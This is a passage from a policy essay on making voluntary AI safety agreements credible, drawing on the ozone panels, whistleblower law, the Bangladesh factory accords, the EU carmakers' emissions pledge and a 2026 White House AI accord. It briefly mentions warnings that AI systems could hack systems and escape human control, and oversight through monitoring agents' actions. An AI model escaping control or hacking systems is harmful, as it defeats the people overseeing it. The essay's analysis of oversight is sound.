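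This made false claims harder to sustain. An engineer who called a substitute unworkable had to convince colleagues whose companies might already be testing it. The committees also considered fairly narrow questions, such as whether a particular use had a technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments then decided how to respond.

The 1989 assessment found that countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000 with technology already emerging. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely by 2000. The assessment was one reason. Others were that scientists had linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs and that DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

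The panel's influence is easier to see in decisions on exemptions. Governments had agreed that from the start of 1994, rich countries would produce halons, which firms used in fire extinguishers, only for essential uses. The experts found that most uses had alternatives and that recycled halon could supply the rest, so governments allowed no new production for that year. The experts found no adequate substitute yet for the CFCs in asthma inhalers, and governments let companies keep making CFCs for that use. A general promise to stop "where feasible" would have left each company to decide what was feasible.

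Many of the people who knew most about substitutes had a financial interest in the answer. In 2012, the treaty's members adopted new conflict-of-interest guidelines in a decision published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The decision refers to a conflict-of-interest committee that the UN's climate science panel had already created. Experts must now declare their interests every year.

The declarations that UNEP publishes are fairly specific. Daniel Verdonik, who co-chairs the fire suppression committee, discloses that he is vice president of a consulting firm that does halon-related work for governments and companies. Helen Tope, a co-chair of the medical and chemicals committee, declares consulting work for governments and industry. A co-chair of the refrigeration committee declares a part-time professorship and consulting work.

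People with commercial interests can serve as long as others know about those interests. Disclosure does not remove bias, but banning people with such interests would have excluded many of the engineers who had themselves replaced the chemicals.

The panels' narrow questions also had a drawback. Many firms replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2016 governments had to agree to cut HFCs too.

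A similar panel could help negotiators judge AI companies' claims about how long a safety test takes or whether a security measure is practical. It would have to work much faster, because companies release new models every few months. It would also need access to more sensitive information, because evidence about a model's dangerous abilities may itself be dangerous. By contrast, an engineer can often show that a refrigerator works without revealing how to make it.

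### What AI employees have told the public

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that broad confidentiality terms in their contracts kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred employees from criticising them over risks, to create anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

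*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, had far more support. At first 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, some anonymously, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown, which they said it currently lacked, but they did not ask for an immediate one. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require.

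The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several senior people at Google, so not all of them were dissidents. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) prominently reported that senior executives had signed. A statement is safer for employees to join if a chief executive has signed it, but outsiders learn less from it about what managers might be hiding.

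Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous in a copy of the list from 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*). Some may have feared for their jobs, while others may have wanted privacy.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could be valuable in an assurance game, where each company would hold back if it expected the others to. But neither the statement nor the staff comments published with it contain test results or internal documents that negotiators could use to check a company's claims.

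Public resignations raise a similar problem. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and might escape human control. Blackburn (2026) used this warning in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* to argue that Congress should act. Coxon gave up a job to give the warning, which is some evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence that the prediction is right.

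When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his safety team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem the team was working on. Someone with access to the company's records could check how much the team received.

Insiders can also check some of the claims executives make. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

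| Claim | What sort of claim it is | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*) | A report of what companies believe | Internal forecasts, and measurements of how much research AI does |
| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything (Coxon) | A prediction | Tests of later models |
| A safety team struggled to get computing power (Leike) | A fact, though "struggled" is a judgement | Records of what the team requested and received |
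| OpenAI paused training after the break-in (Altman) | A fact | Records of its training runs |

Opinions about risk can still help start negotiations. A week after the July statement appeared, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). But once negotiators discuss how long a test should last or how much a safeguard would cost, they need facts that somebody can check.

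### What protects insiders who speak

Employees of AI companies often sign two agreements that can keep them quiet. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if they rely only on public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the case, but the law offered him little protection (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Most American whistleblower laws that cover private companies protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, but a company can take a serious risk with AI without breaking any law.

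Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report some risks that are not otherwise illegal, but only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report that a company has broken SB 53 itself. However, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk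 of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not be protected.

European law covers more people. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They can report to the company or to the authorities. They can also go public if their reports don't lead to proper action in time, or if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

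The directive protects only reports of lawbreaking. This is less of a limitation in Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be illegal. It is less certain how much the directive would help an engineer who works in California for an American company.

The main federal proposal in the United States is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

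A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could generally sue if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No employment contract could take these rights away.

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can act on them. It does not mention journalists or the public. It would therefore protect an employee who gave Congress a worrying test result, but not one who published a resignation letter like Coxon's.

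In September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate failed to open debate on that bill in July and had not done so by early November, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports.

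If Congress does not pass these protections before the new members take their seats in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The change will not necessarily hurt the bill's chances, since it has sponsors from both parties.

These laws mainly protect people who report dangers or lawbreaking. An engineer who reveals that a supposedly expensive safeguard is cheap may have no protection, unless the company's refusal to use it amounts to ignoring a serious danger. Negotiators may therefore need to require companies to disclose costs, or get that information from an expert panel.

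### Trade secrets, selective leaks and shares

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A leaked description of a security weakness could help thieves steal a model, and a leaked training method could help a competitor. Signatories of the 2024 letter accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. A law can reduce the risk of such leaks by protecting disclosures to officials but not to the public, as Grassley's bill would. This works only if officials can keep secrets and understand what they receive.

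An expert panel can publish its conclusion without publishing the data behind it. But if the panel's members work for rival companies, competition law is a reason to have independent staff collect each company's detailed costs and release plans and give the panel only what it needs.

Insiders may also be mistaken or reveal only what supports their case. An employee who sees one alarming test may not know that colleagues repeated it and found an error. Someone who has quarrelled with a manager may leak the worst document out of a hundred. Even when the law protects an insider for reporting honestly, investigators can still check the report by asking for the remaining documents, looking for other witnesses and letting the company reply.

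Even an unreliable insider can be useful. In the example of the polluting firm, an adviser who is right about its costs four times out of five would raise the average agreed cut from 10 units to 13. An adviser who always says costs are low would not help, because the government would learn nothing about the particular firm.

Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to keep quiet about problems that could lower its value, so a warning is more credible when the person giving it stands to lose money by speaking up, as Kokotajlo did. When employees with shares support a joint slowdown, their motives are harder to interpret, because a slowdown could reduce a leading company's growth or protect its lead.

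Employees of AI companies who advise on an agreement could declare their shares, as the ozone experts declare their consulting work. A panel on AI safeguards would also need engineers from smaller developers and from companies that buy AI, as well as academics with no shares in any of these companies. Balancing employees of one leading company with employees of another would not be enough, because both may gain from rules that keep smaller competitors out.

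## What civil society adds, and when it is left out

Insiders can reveal what a firm knows, but somebody outside the firm has to put that knowledge to use. Governments can do so, and so can civil society, a loose term for organisations that are neither government bodies nor businesses, such as trade unions, campaign groups and independent research institutes. They can play four roles in a multi-firm agreement:

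- creating the pressure that brings firms to the table;
- bargaining over the terms;
- holding rights that they can enforce if a firm breaks the agreement;
- publishing what firms do.

A group may have one role without the others. Campaigners who had no part in writing a text can shame companies into signing it, and a union can help write a promise that it has no power to enforce.

Some of the best evidence comes from the clothing industry in Bangladesh, where two groups of companies made rival agreements on factory safety in 2013. Unions co-signed one, and companies ran the other.

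### How clothing brands came to sign

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka. The bank and shops on its lower floors closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in under pressure from their employers. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) reports that auditors had recently checked two of the factories inside against an industry code of conduct.

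In 2012, before the collapse, unions and labour-rights groups asked clothing brands to sign a memorandum on paying for safer buildings. It needed at least four companies to sign, and too few did. After the collapse, the memorandum became the starting point for the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Forty brands signed the Accord at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

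The proposal stalled until the deaths made it embarrassing to refuse. It is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from campaigners and how much from news of the deaths. In the twelve European agreements De Clercq compared, consumer pressure had almost no relationship with performance. It may matter more for clothing, though, because shoppers know the brands by name, while few could name the company that runs their nearest power station.

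### One agreement with unions and one without

Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord with eight Bangladeshi unions and the brands, most of which were European. Four labour-rights groups signed as witnesses. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair. Brands agreed to contribute up to $500,000 each, depending on their size, and to keep up their orders from Bangladesh for two years so that factory owners would have income while they made repairs. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the decision.

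Some American companies, led by Walmart and Gap, would not accept these legal obligations. In July 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members. The members promised inspections, training and public reports, but their only legal obligation was to pay fees. Brands held four seats on the Alliance's board, while unions had none and could only advise through a labour committee.

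The difference mattered to workers who refused to enter a dangerous building. The Accord protected anyone who believed the building was unsafe, while the Alliance protected workers only if there was an imminent and serious danger to life. A factory that punished workers for raising safety concerns lost the business of every Accord brand, but under the Alliance each brand decided whether to keep buying from it. The Alliance had no rule against such reprisals for its first nine months. It added one after its labour committee asked for it, so even an advisory role could have some influence.

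### Inspections and repairs

NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) puts the two schemes' own figures side by side as they stood early that year.

| Early 2017 | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories inspected | more than 1,600 | 744 |
| Hazards fixed | 75% | 75% |
| Factories that had completed every repair | 7 | 72 |
| Factories behind schedule | 94% | 35% |
| Factory safety committees | 330 | 140 |

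On these figures, the Accord, which had union signatories, did not get repairs done any faster than the Alliance. The Alliance looks better on completed factories and deadlines. But the two schemes collected their data differently, and the Accord's 75% includes repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet verified. The Accord also covered more than twice as many factories. Both schemes left out most of the country's factories, including thousands of small subcontractors.

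The Alliance was also more open about complaints in one respect. It published monthly figures from a telephone helpline, which had taken about 127,000 calls by March 2017. The Accord reported that it had resolved 78 safety complaints but did not report how many it had received.

By the time the Alliance closed in December 2018, its factories had completed 93% of repairs, and 428 had finished all the important items on their original lists, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the Alliance had dropped 178 factories for lack of progress. Dropping slow factories raises the average for those that remain but does nothing for workers at the dropped factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group that witnessed the Accord, put the Accord's repair rate at 89%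 of more than 100,000 hazards.

The larger difference came afterwards. The Alliance's members planned to hire a local company to monitor their suppliers, while the unions and brands behind the Accord renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023. By September 2026, 300 companies had signed its international successor. A Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, now carries out the inspections. According to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), it had verified repairs for 80% of 154,743 hazards at 1,766 factories by the end of March. Inspectors had found 59,542 of those hazards on return visits, so a single round of inspections would have missed more than a third of them. Some of the hardest work is unfinished, with repairs verified for only 54% of the hazards involving fire alarms and 52% of those involving sprinklers and similar systems. The council changed its method in January 2026,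 so these rates can't be compared with earlier ones.

The Accord's unions may be one reason it lasted, since they wanted worker protections to continue after the publicity faded. However, the brands that joined had accepted heavier obligations from the start, and might have been more willing to continue anyway.

### Taking two brands to arbitration

In 2016 the unions IndustriALL and UNI used their right to arbitration against two brands. They accused the brands of failing to make factories fix hazards on time or to ensure that the factories could afford the repairs (IndustriALL, *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, 2018).

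According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that they could hear both cases, and both brands then settled before the main hearing, due in March 2018. One of them agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for supporting workers, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018).

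That is about $13,000 per factory, compared with an estimated $250,000 to $350,000 for a complete set of repairs. The effect on other brands may have been worth more than the money, because they now knew that the unions would bring a case. But since the cases were settled, the arbitrators never ruled on how far the Accord obliged brands to pay for repairs. NYU Stern had concluded that neither scheme firmly obliged them to.

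The public never learned which brands were involved in the arbitrations, because the arbitrators kept the names confidential. The unions could enforce their rights, but they could not use the cases to warn shoppers. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) explains that the arbitration clause did not address several key issues, which the two sides and the arbitrators had to settle during the cases. The 2018 version of the Accord named a place for the hearings and a body to administer them.

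### What changed for workers

*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) used national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with people in a mix of other industries where pay and conditions had followed a similar path before the collapse. Garment workers' conditions, including safety and benefits, improved by 0.45 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 67th percentile. In late 2013, women's wages were about 20% higher than expected from the comparison, but by 2016 they were 20% to 25% lower than expected. Men's wages were close to the expected level by 2016.

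Factories paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed them for lower prices, so women may have borne part of the cost through lower pay. But the estimates cannot isolate the effect of the Accord or the Alliance, because they cover everything that changed after Rana Plaza, including a higher minimum wage and brands' new reluctance to buy from small subcontractors.

A randomised trial gives cleaner evidence about one part of the Alliance's work. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees did little. In the trial, described in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024), the Alliance enforced the law at 41 randomly chosen factories and waited about 11 months before enforcing it at another 43. The share of committees that carried out a required risk assessment rose from 15% to 56%, according to IGC's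 *Improving labour standards*, which describes an earlier version of the study.

Safety improved by 0.16 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 56th percentiles. In factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15% to 16%. Boudreau found no loss of wages or jobs. The gains came mainly from well-managed factories, and after nine or ten months the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. The Alliance paid for part of the research but had no right to review or block it.

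The trial is good evidence that giving workers a say makes factories somewhat safer. But it studied a scheme run by companies, not the Accord, so it cannot show whether unions need to sign the agreement itself.

A survey of 1,500 workers in 2017 cannot show this either. *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?* (Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman, 2020) found that 92% of workers in factories under either scheme thought building safety had improved since Rana Plaza, against 53% elsewhere. Larger factories were more likely to be covered, but the gap was also wide among small ones. But more than half of the workers were in factories under both schemes, and only 1.5% were in factories under the Alliance alone.

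Better data might still not settle which design worked best, because the two schemes influenced each other. Donaghey and Reinecke found that the Alliance copied features of the Accord to defend its credibility. The two also agreed on common safety standards and accepted each other's inspections. Without the Accord as a rival, the Alliance might have done much less, so a simple comparison of the two could understate what the unions contributed.

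### When outsiders cannot see or speak

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human-rights groups, academics and investors. Its members agreed on how companies should respond when governments demand censorship or users' data, and independent assessors checked the companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, belonged from the start but left in October 2013, after leaked documents revealed how much data American intelligence agencies obtained from technology companies. Secrecy orders prevented the companies from telling other members what the government had made them do, and the foundation doubted that even an independent audit could uncover it.

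Other rights groups stayed, and could reasonably argue that the initiative was still useful for resisting demands from other governments. But membership does not give a group access to information that the law forbids companies to share. AI agreements could have the same problem, because the results of testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks can be secret.

Access Now, another digital-rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice for AI together with outsiders. Access Now had seen no sign that the partnership changed what its member companies did or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and the partnership did not support one. Non-profits made up more than half of the partnership's members, but they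 had no power over what the companies did with their advice.

A public resignation can create pressure, but the group can do it only once, and gives up its access in the process.

In February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections, and others joined later. The signatories promised to work on detecting this content, respond to it on their platforms and tell the public about their policies. They also promised to keep engaging with civil society, but gave nobody outside the companies the right to decide whether they had kept these promises.

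A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed what the signatories had disclosed. They had reported various activities, but the accord did not require them to use a common format or to let anyone verify their reports. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging how well each company had done. AI fakes seem to have influenced the 2024 elections less than many people feared, but without comparable figures it is hard to know whether the accord helped.

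### Who was in the room for the AI agreements

AI companies negotiated their July 2023 commitments with the White House. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) objected that the text gave civil society no part in oversight. Companies could choose whether to consult outside groups while developing safety standards. Morar and Trivedi, who worked at a think tank, wanted companies to consult outsiders continuously and to agree with them on consequences for failure.

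In the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company agreed to explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders such as civil society in judging its risks and its compliance. A company could therefore comply by explaining that it involves nobody. No union, consumer group or research institute signed the September 2026 White House accord. The EU code is the main exception, since independent experts drafted it with comments from about 1,000 participants, including some from civil society.

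Outside groups have been most active in creating pressure and publishing information, for example through scorecards of AI companies. The American agreements give them no rights like those IndustriALL and UNI used in 2016, and in Europe the Commission holds the power to enforce the law behind the code.

It is also less obvious who should hold such rights for AI. In Bangladesh, the people in danger were factory workers, and unions could plausibly speak for them, although few factories had a working union. A serious AI accident could harm almost anyone, and no organisation represents everyone. Unions could speak for workers who use AI or lose jobs to it, but they have no special claim to speak for people at risk from a cyberattack.

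### The case against a wide table

Adding parties to a negotiation can slow it down, as citizens' groups did in America's Project XL. A year's delay would matter more in AI than in most industries because the field moves so fast. Morar and Trivedi accept that consultation might take longer, but expect it to produce more credible standards.

Including more parties in a negotiation may also weaken the agreement, because the more parties have to consent, the more likely they are to settle for vague terms. Kerret and Tal (2005), in *Greenwash or Green Gain?*, cite the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who argues that agreements reached by consensus can lead to worse policy. Negotiators may not be candid, and they may take up only the issues on which agreement looks possible.

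Finally, companies may choose or fund the outsiders. IndustriALL and an international union confederation told their Bangladeshi affiliates not to join the Alliance's labour committee. The Alliance instead found union advisers among affiliates of a Marxist-Leninist federation. A group that depends on company grants may also hesitate to criticise its donors. The Accord reduced this problem by contractually requiring brands to contribute, so a brand could not legally stop paying because it disliked an inspection report.

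European research supports only some of these objections. Roller, Gebers and colleagues (1998), in *New Instruments for Sustainability*, examined eight environmental agreements, six of which only industry and government had negotiated. Negotiations took three to five years for five of the eight, so at least three of these slow negotiations involved only industry and government. Excluding other groups did not guarantee demanding terms either. Only just over a third of the eight agreements had targets that were ambitious compared with what other policies might have achieved.

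But Roller and colleagues also found little sign that wider participation would have improved the six narrow agreements. The one exception required consumers to act, so involving their representatives would have helped. The finding is more believable because the research team included environmental organisations, which had reason to hope for the opposite result. Still, it rests on a few cases and on judgements about what might have happened.

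The same researchers did see value in publishing agreements and their results, because public awareness puts pressure on the parties to deliver. AI companies and a government could follow this advice by negotiating quickly among themselves, provided they published results in a form that outsiders could compare and gave an outside body the right to bring a claim. It is hard to get companies to agree to that last condition. Brands accepted binding arbitration in Bangladesh because unions insisted on it while the brands were under intense public pressure, and the companies that wrote the Alliance's terms without unions left arbitration out.

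## How the terms are written: targets, thresholds and deadlines

The clothing unions in Bangladesh could take a brand to arbitration, but the agreement did not clearly state how much a brand had to pay for repairs. A right to bring a claim is much less useful when the two sides can argue about what the promise meant. Negotiators can prevent some of these arguments by writing precise terms, although they can often agree only because the wording is vague.

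### The parts of a clause

An outsider who wants to test whether a firm has kept a promise may need to know eight things.

| Part of the clause | What the outsider needs to know |
|---|---|
| Duty | Who must do what |
| Measure | What counts as having done it |
| Baseline | Where the measurement starts |
| Date | When the firm must have done it |
| Trigger | Which event, if any, brings the duty into force |
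| Exceptions | When the firm may hold back from doing it |
| Outsiders | What changes if competitors do not follow |
| Revision | Who may change the terms, and how |

Some targets, thresholds and deadlines are easy to write precisely. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating frontier AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days. A developer could tell from its own records whether the rules applied to it and whether a report was late.

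Choosing what to measure is harder, because the easiest things to count are often poor guides to danger. Developers will probably need less computing power over time to build a dangerous model, so Anthropic's framework includes a yearly review and an eventual switch to measures of capability. But those measures are still immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes another proposal for federal rules because several duties depended on the term "severe risk", which the proposal never defined. It adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the incidents that companies must report still have no settled definition.

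A loose baseline can let firms count work they have already done toward their targets. British plants did this when their sectors chose baseline years that predated the climate agreements.

Dates are simple to check, but AI agreements often need a trigger instead, because nobody knows when a model will first be able to do something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes using a failed test for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. A company that chooses when to test can delay the trigger, unless the clause also sets a timetable for testing. Amodei wants companies to assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only at release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

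A clause about firms outside the agreement can undo its other commitments. For instance, the OpenAI rule that Rodriguez describes allows weaker safeguards when a competitor cuts corners on safety. How much such a rule weakens a promise depends on who decides whether the competitor has cut corners and how far the company may then lower its own safeguards.

Revision matters most when a firm can rewrite its promise alone. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had by then set general capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October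 2024 revision, with the change shown in a marked-up document on its website. The original promise was precise enough for a journalist to notice the gap, but Anthropic had already replaced it.

### The carmakers' promise of 140 grams

In July 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The target was about 25% below the 1995 baseline, with emissions measured in an official laboratory test. ACEA made the commitment on the assumption that foreign competitors would accept an equivalent one, and the Japanese and Korean associations soon promised to reach the same figure by 2009.

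The table compares European Environment Agency figures for all new cars with a straight path from the 1995 average to the target.

| Year | Actual average (g/km) | Straight path to 140 (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | 186 |
| 2000 | 172 | 168 |
| 2001 | 170 | 165 |
| 2002 | 167 | 161 |
| 2003 | 166 | 158 |
| 2004 | 163 | 154 |
| 2005 | 162 | 151 |
| 2006 | 161 | 147 |
| 2007 | 159 | 144 |
| 2008 | 154 | 140 |

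The industry missed by about 14 grams. ACEA's own members did slightly better than the overall average, but they missed too.

A firm could meet the interim target and still be well behind the pace needed to reach the final one. ACEA had promised to reach 165 to 170 g/km by 2003, and its members did so. But a car fleet at 166 g/km that year still had to improve by about 5 grams a year to reach 140 on time, twice as fast as it had since 1995. ACEA expected new technology to deliver more of the savings later, so a loose interim target was defensible.

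The agreement also set no target for any single company. In 2008 Fiat's new cars averaged about 138 g/km and Daimler's about 175, and neither company had broken a promise of its own. Fiat sold mostly small cars and Daimler mostly large ones, so a uniform limit would have been much harder for Daimler to meet. ACEA could have negotiated a different figure for each member, but then rival companies would have had to agree on who should pay. Under the Dutch covenants, by contrast, a firm's permit fixed its share.

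Carmakers decided which engines to offer, but they could say, with some justification, that they didn't control the result, because buyers decided how many large cars to buy. The measure was also narrow, and firms made progress towards the target partly by adding to another kind of pollution. Diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre but more nitrogen oxides, grew from under a quarter of sales to about half.

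In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the target and announced that it would propose a law. The EU adopted the law in April 2009. It set an average of 130 g/km, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target, with a fine for exceeding it:

target = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

Here M is the average weight of the manufacturer's new cars in kilograms. A manufacturer whose cars averaged 1,572 kg had to reach 139 g/km, and one whose cars averaged 1,172 kg had to reach 121 g/km. The formula settled each manufacturer's share of the reduction, a question the voluntary agreement had avoided.

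The average fell to 127 g/km in 2013 and 120 in 2015. It had dropped by about 2.5 grams a year before 2008, and by nearly 5 a year afterwards. The law was not the only cause, since many governments had also begun to tax cars by their emissions. Some of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The gap between test results and emissions on the road widened during those years, so the effect of even an exact target depends on how accurate the test is.

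### The White House accord, clause by clause

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has one page of text and no numbers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses.

Under the first clause, on "robust internal controls", each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An outsider could easily recognise a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but the company's duty is to have controls, so it could answer that it had them and they failed.

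The second clause requires an internal team to make sure that these controls are "operating as intended" and that any problems are fixed. The third has an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing. The words "as intended" are a weakness because each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose one company plans to review 1% of its AI agents' actions and does so, while another plans to review all of them and manages 95%. Only the first company's controls are operating as intended, although the second company is far more careful.

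Under the fourth clause, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

The wording makes it somewhat unclear how firm the duty is. In Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish the four layers, which usually signals advice. But the text also states that the signatories "are committed to doing this". One reading is that the accord advises the whole industry and commits six companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that far more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and that it is unclear whether the other companies will adopt the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

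Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can hire a different auditor, who can use different tests. The accord has no penalty, though Trump called it morally binding. Its only provision for revision is a remark that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

A government group now follows up on the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, including Andrew Ferguson, the competition regulator who had objected to an antitrust exemption. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and CNA reports the dates they set.

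| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to test, because each company will either have hired an auditor by New Year's Day or not. The promise about board meetings is weaker, since a company whose committee first met in March could still say it had aimed for January. The companies also have not agreed what the minimum standards must contain, so six very different documents could all meet the deadline.

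Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of audits and reviews. He has a point about coverage, since Meta and xAI both accepted outside auditors after refusing all or part of the European code. The vaguest clause, on meeting to set common standards, may also prove useful. Altman has cited it as a reason for the companies to discuss a shared measure of AI progress.

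Critics can argue that the accord asks for little that is new. Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have internal safety teams. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the major labs already test their models and use outside testers before release, but that this doesn't give the tests any force. Zvi was discussing Amodei's plan for a law, but the objection applies at least as well to a voluntary accord. Amodei, who signed the accord, has himself warned that under self-regulation a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

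### Two limits proposed on 30 November

Two months after signing the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for more specific limits within hours of each other. Anthropic's was in the second part of Amodei's essay on pacing. OpenAI's was *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

| Part of the clause | Amodei's waiting period | Altman and Brockman's thresholds |
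|---|---|---|
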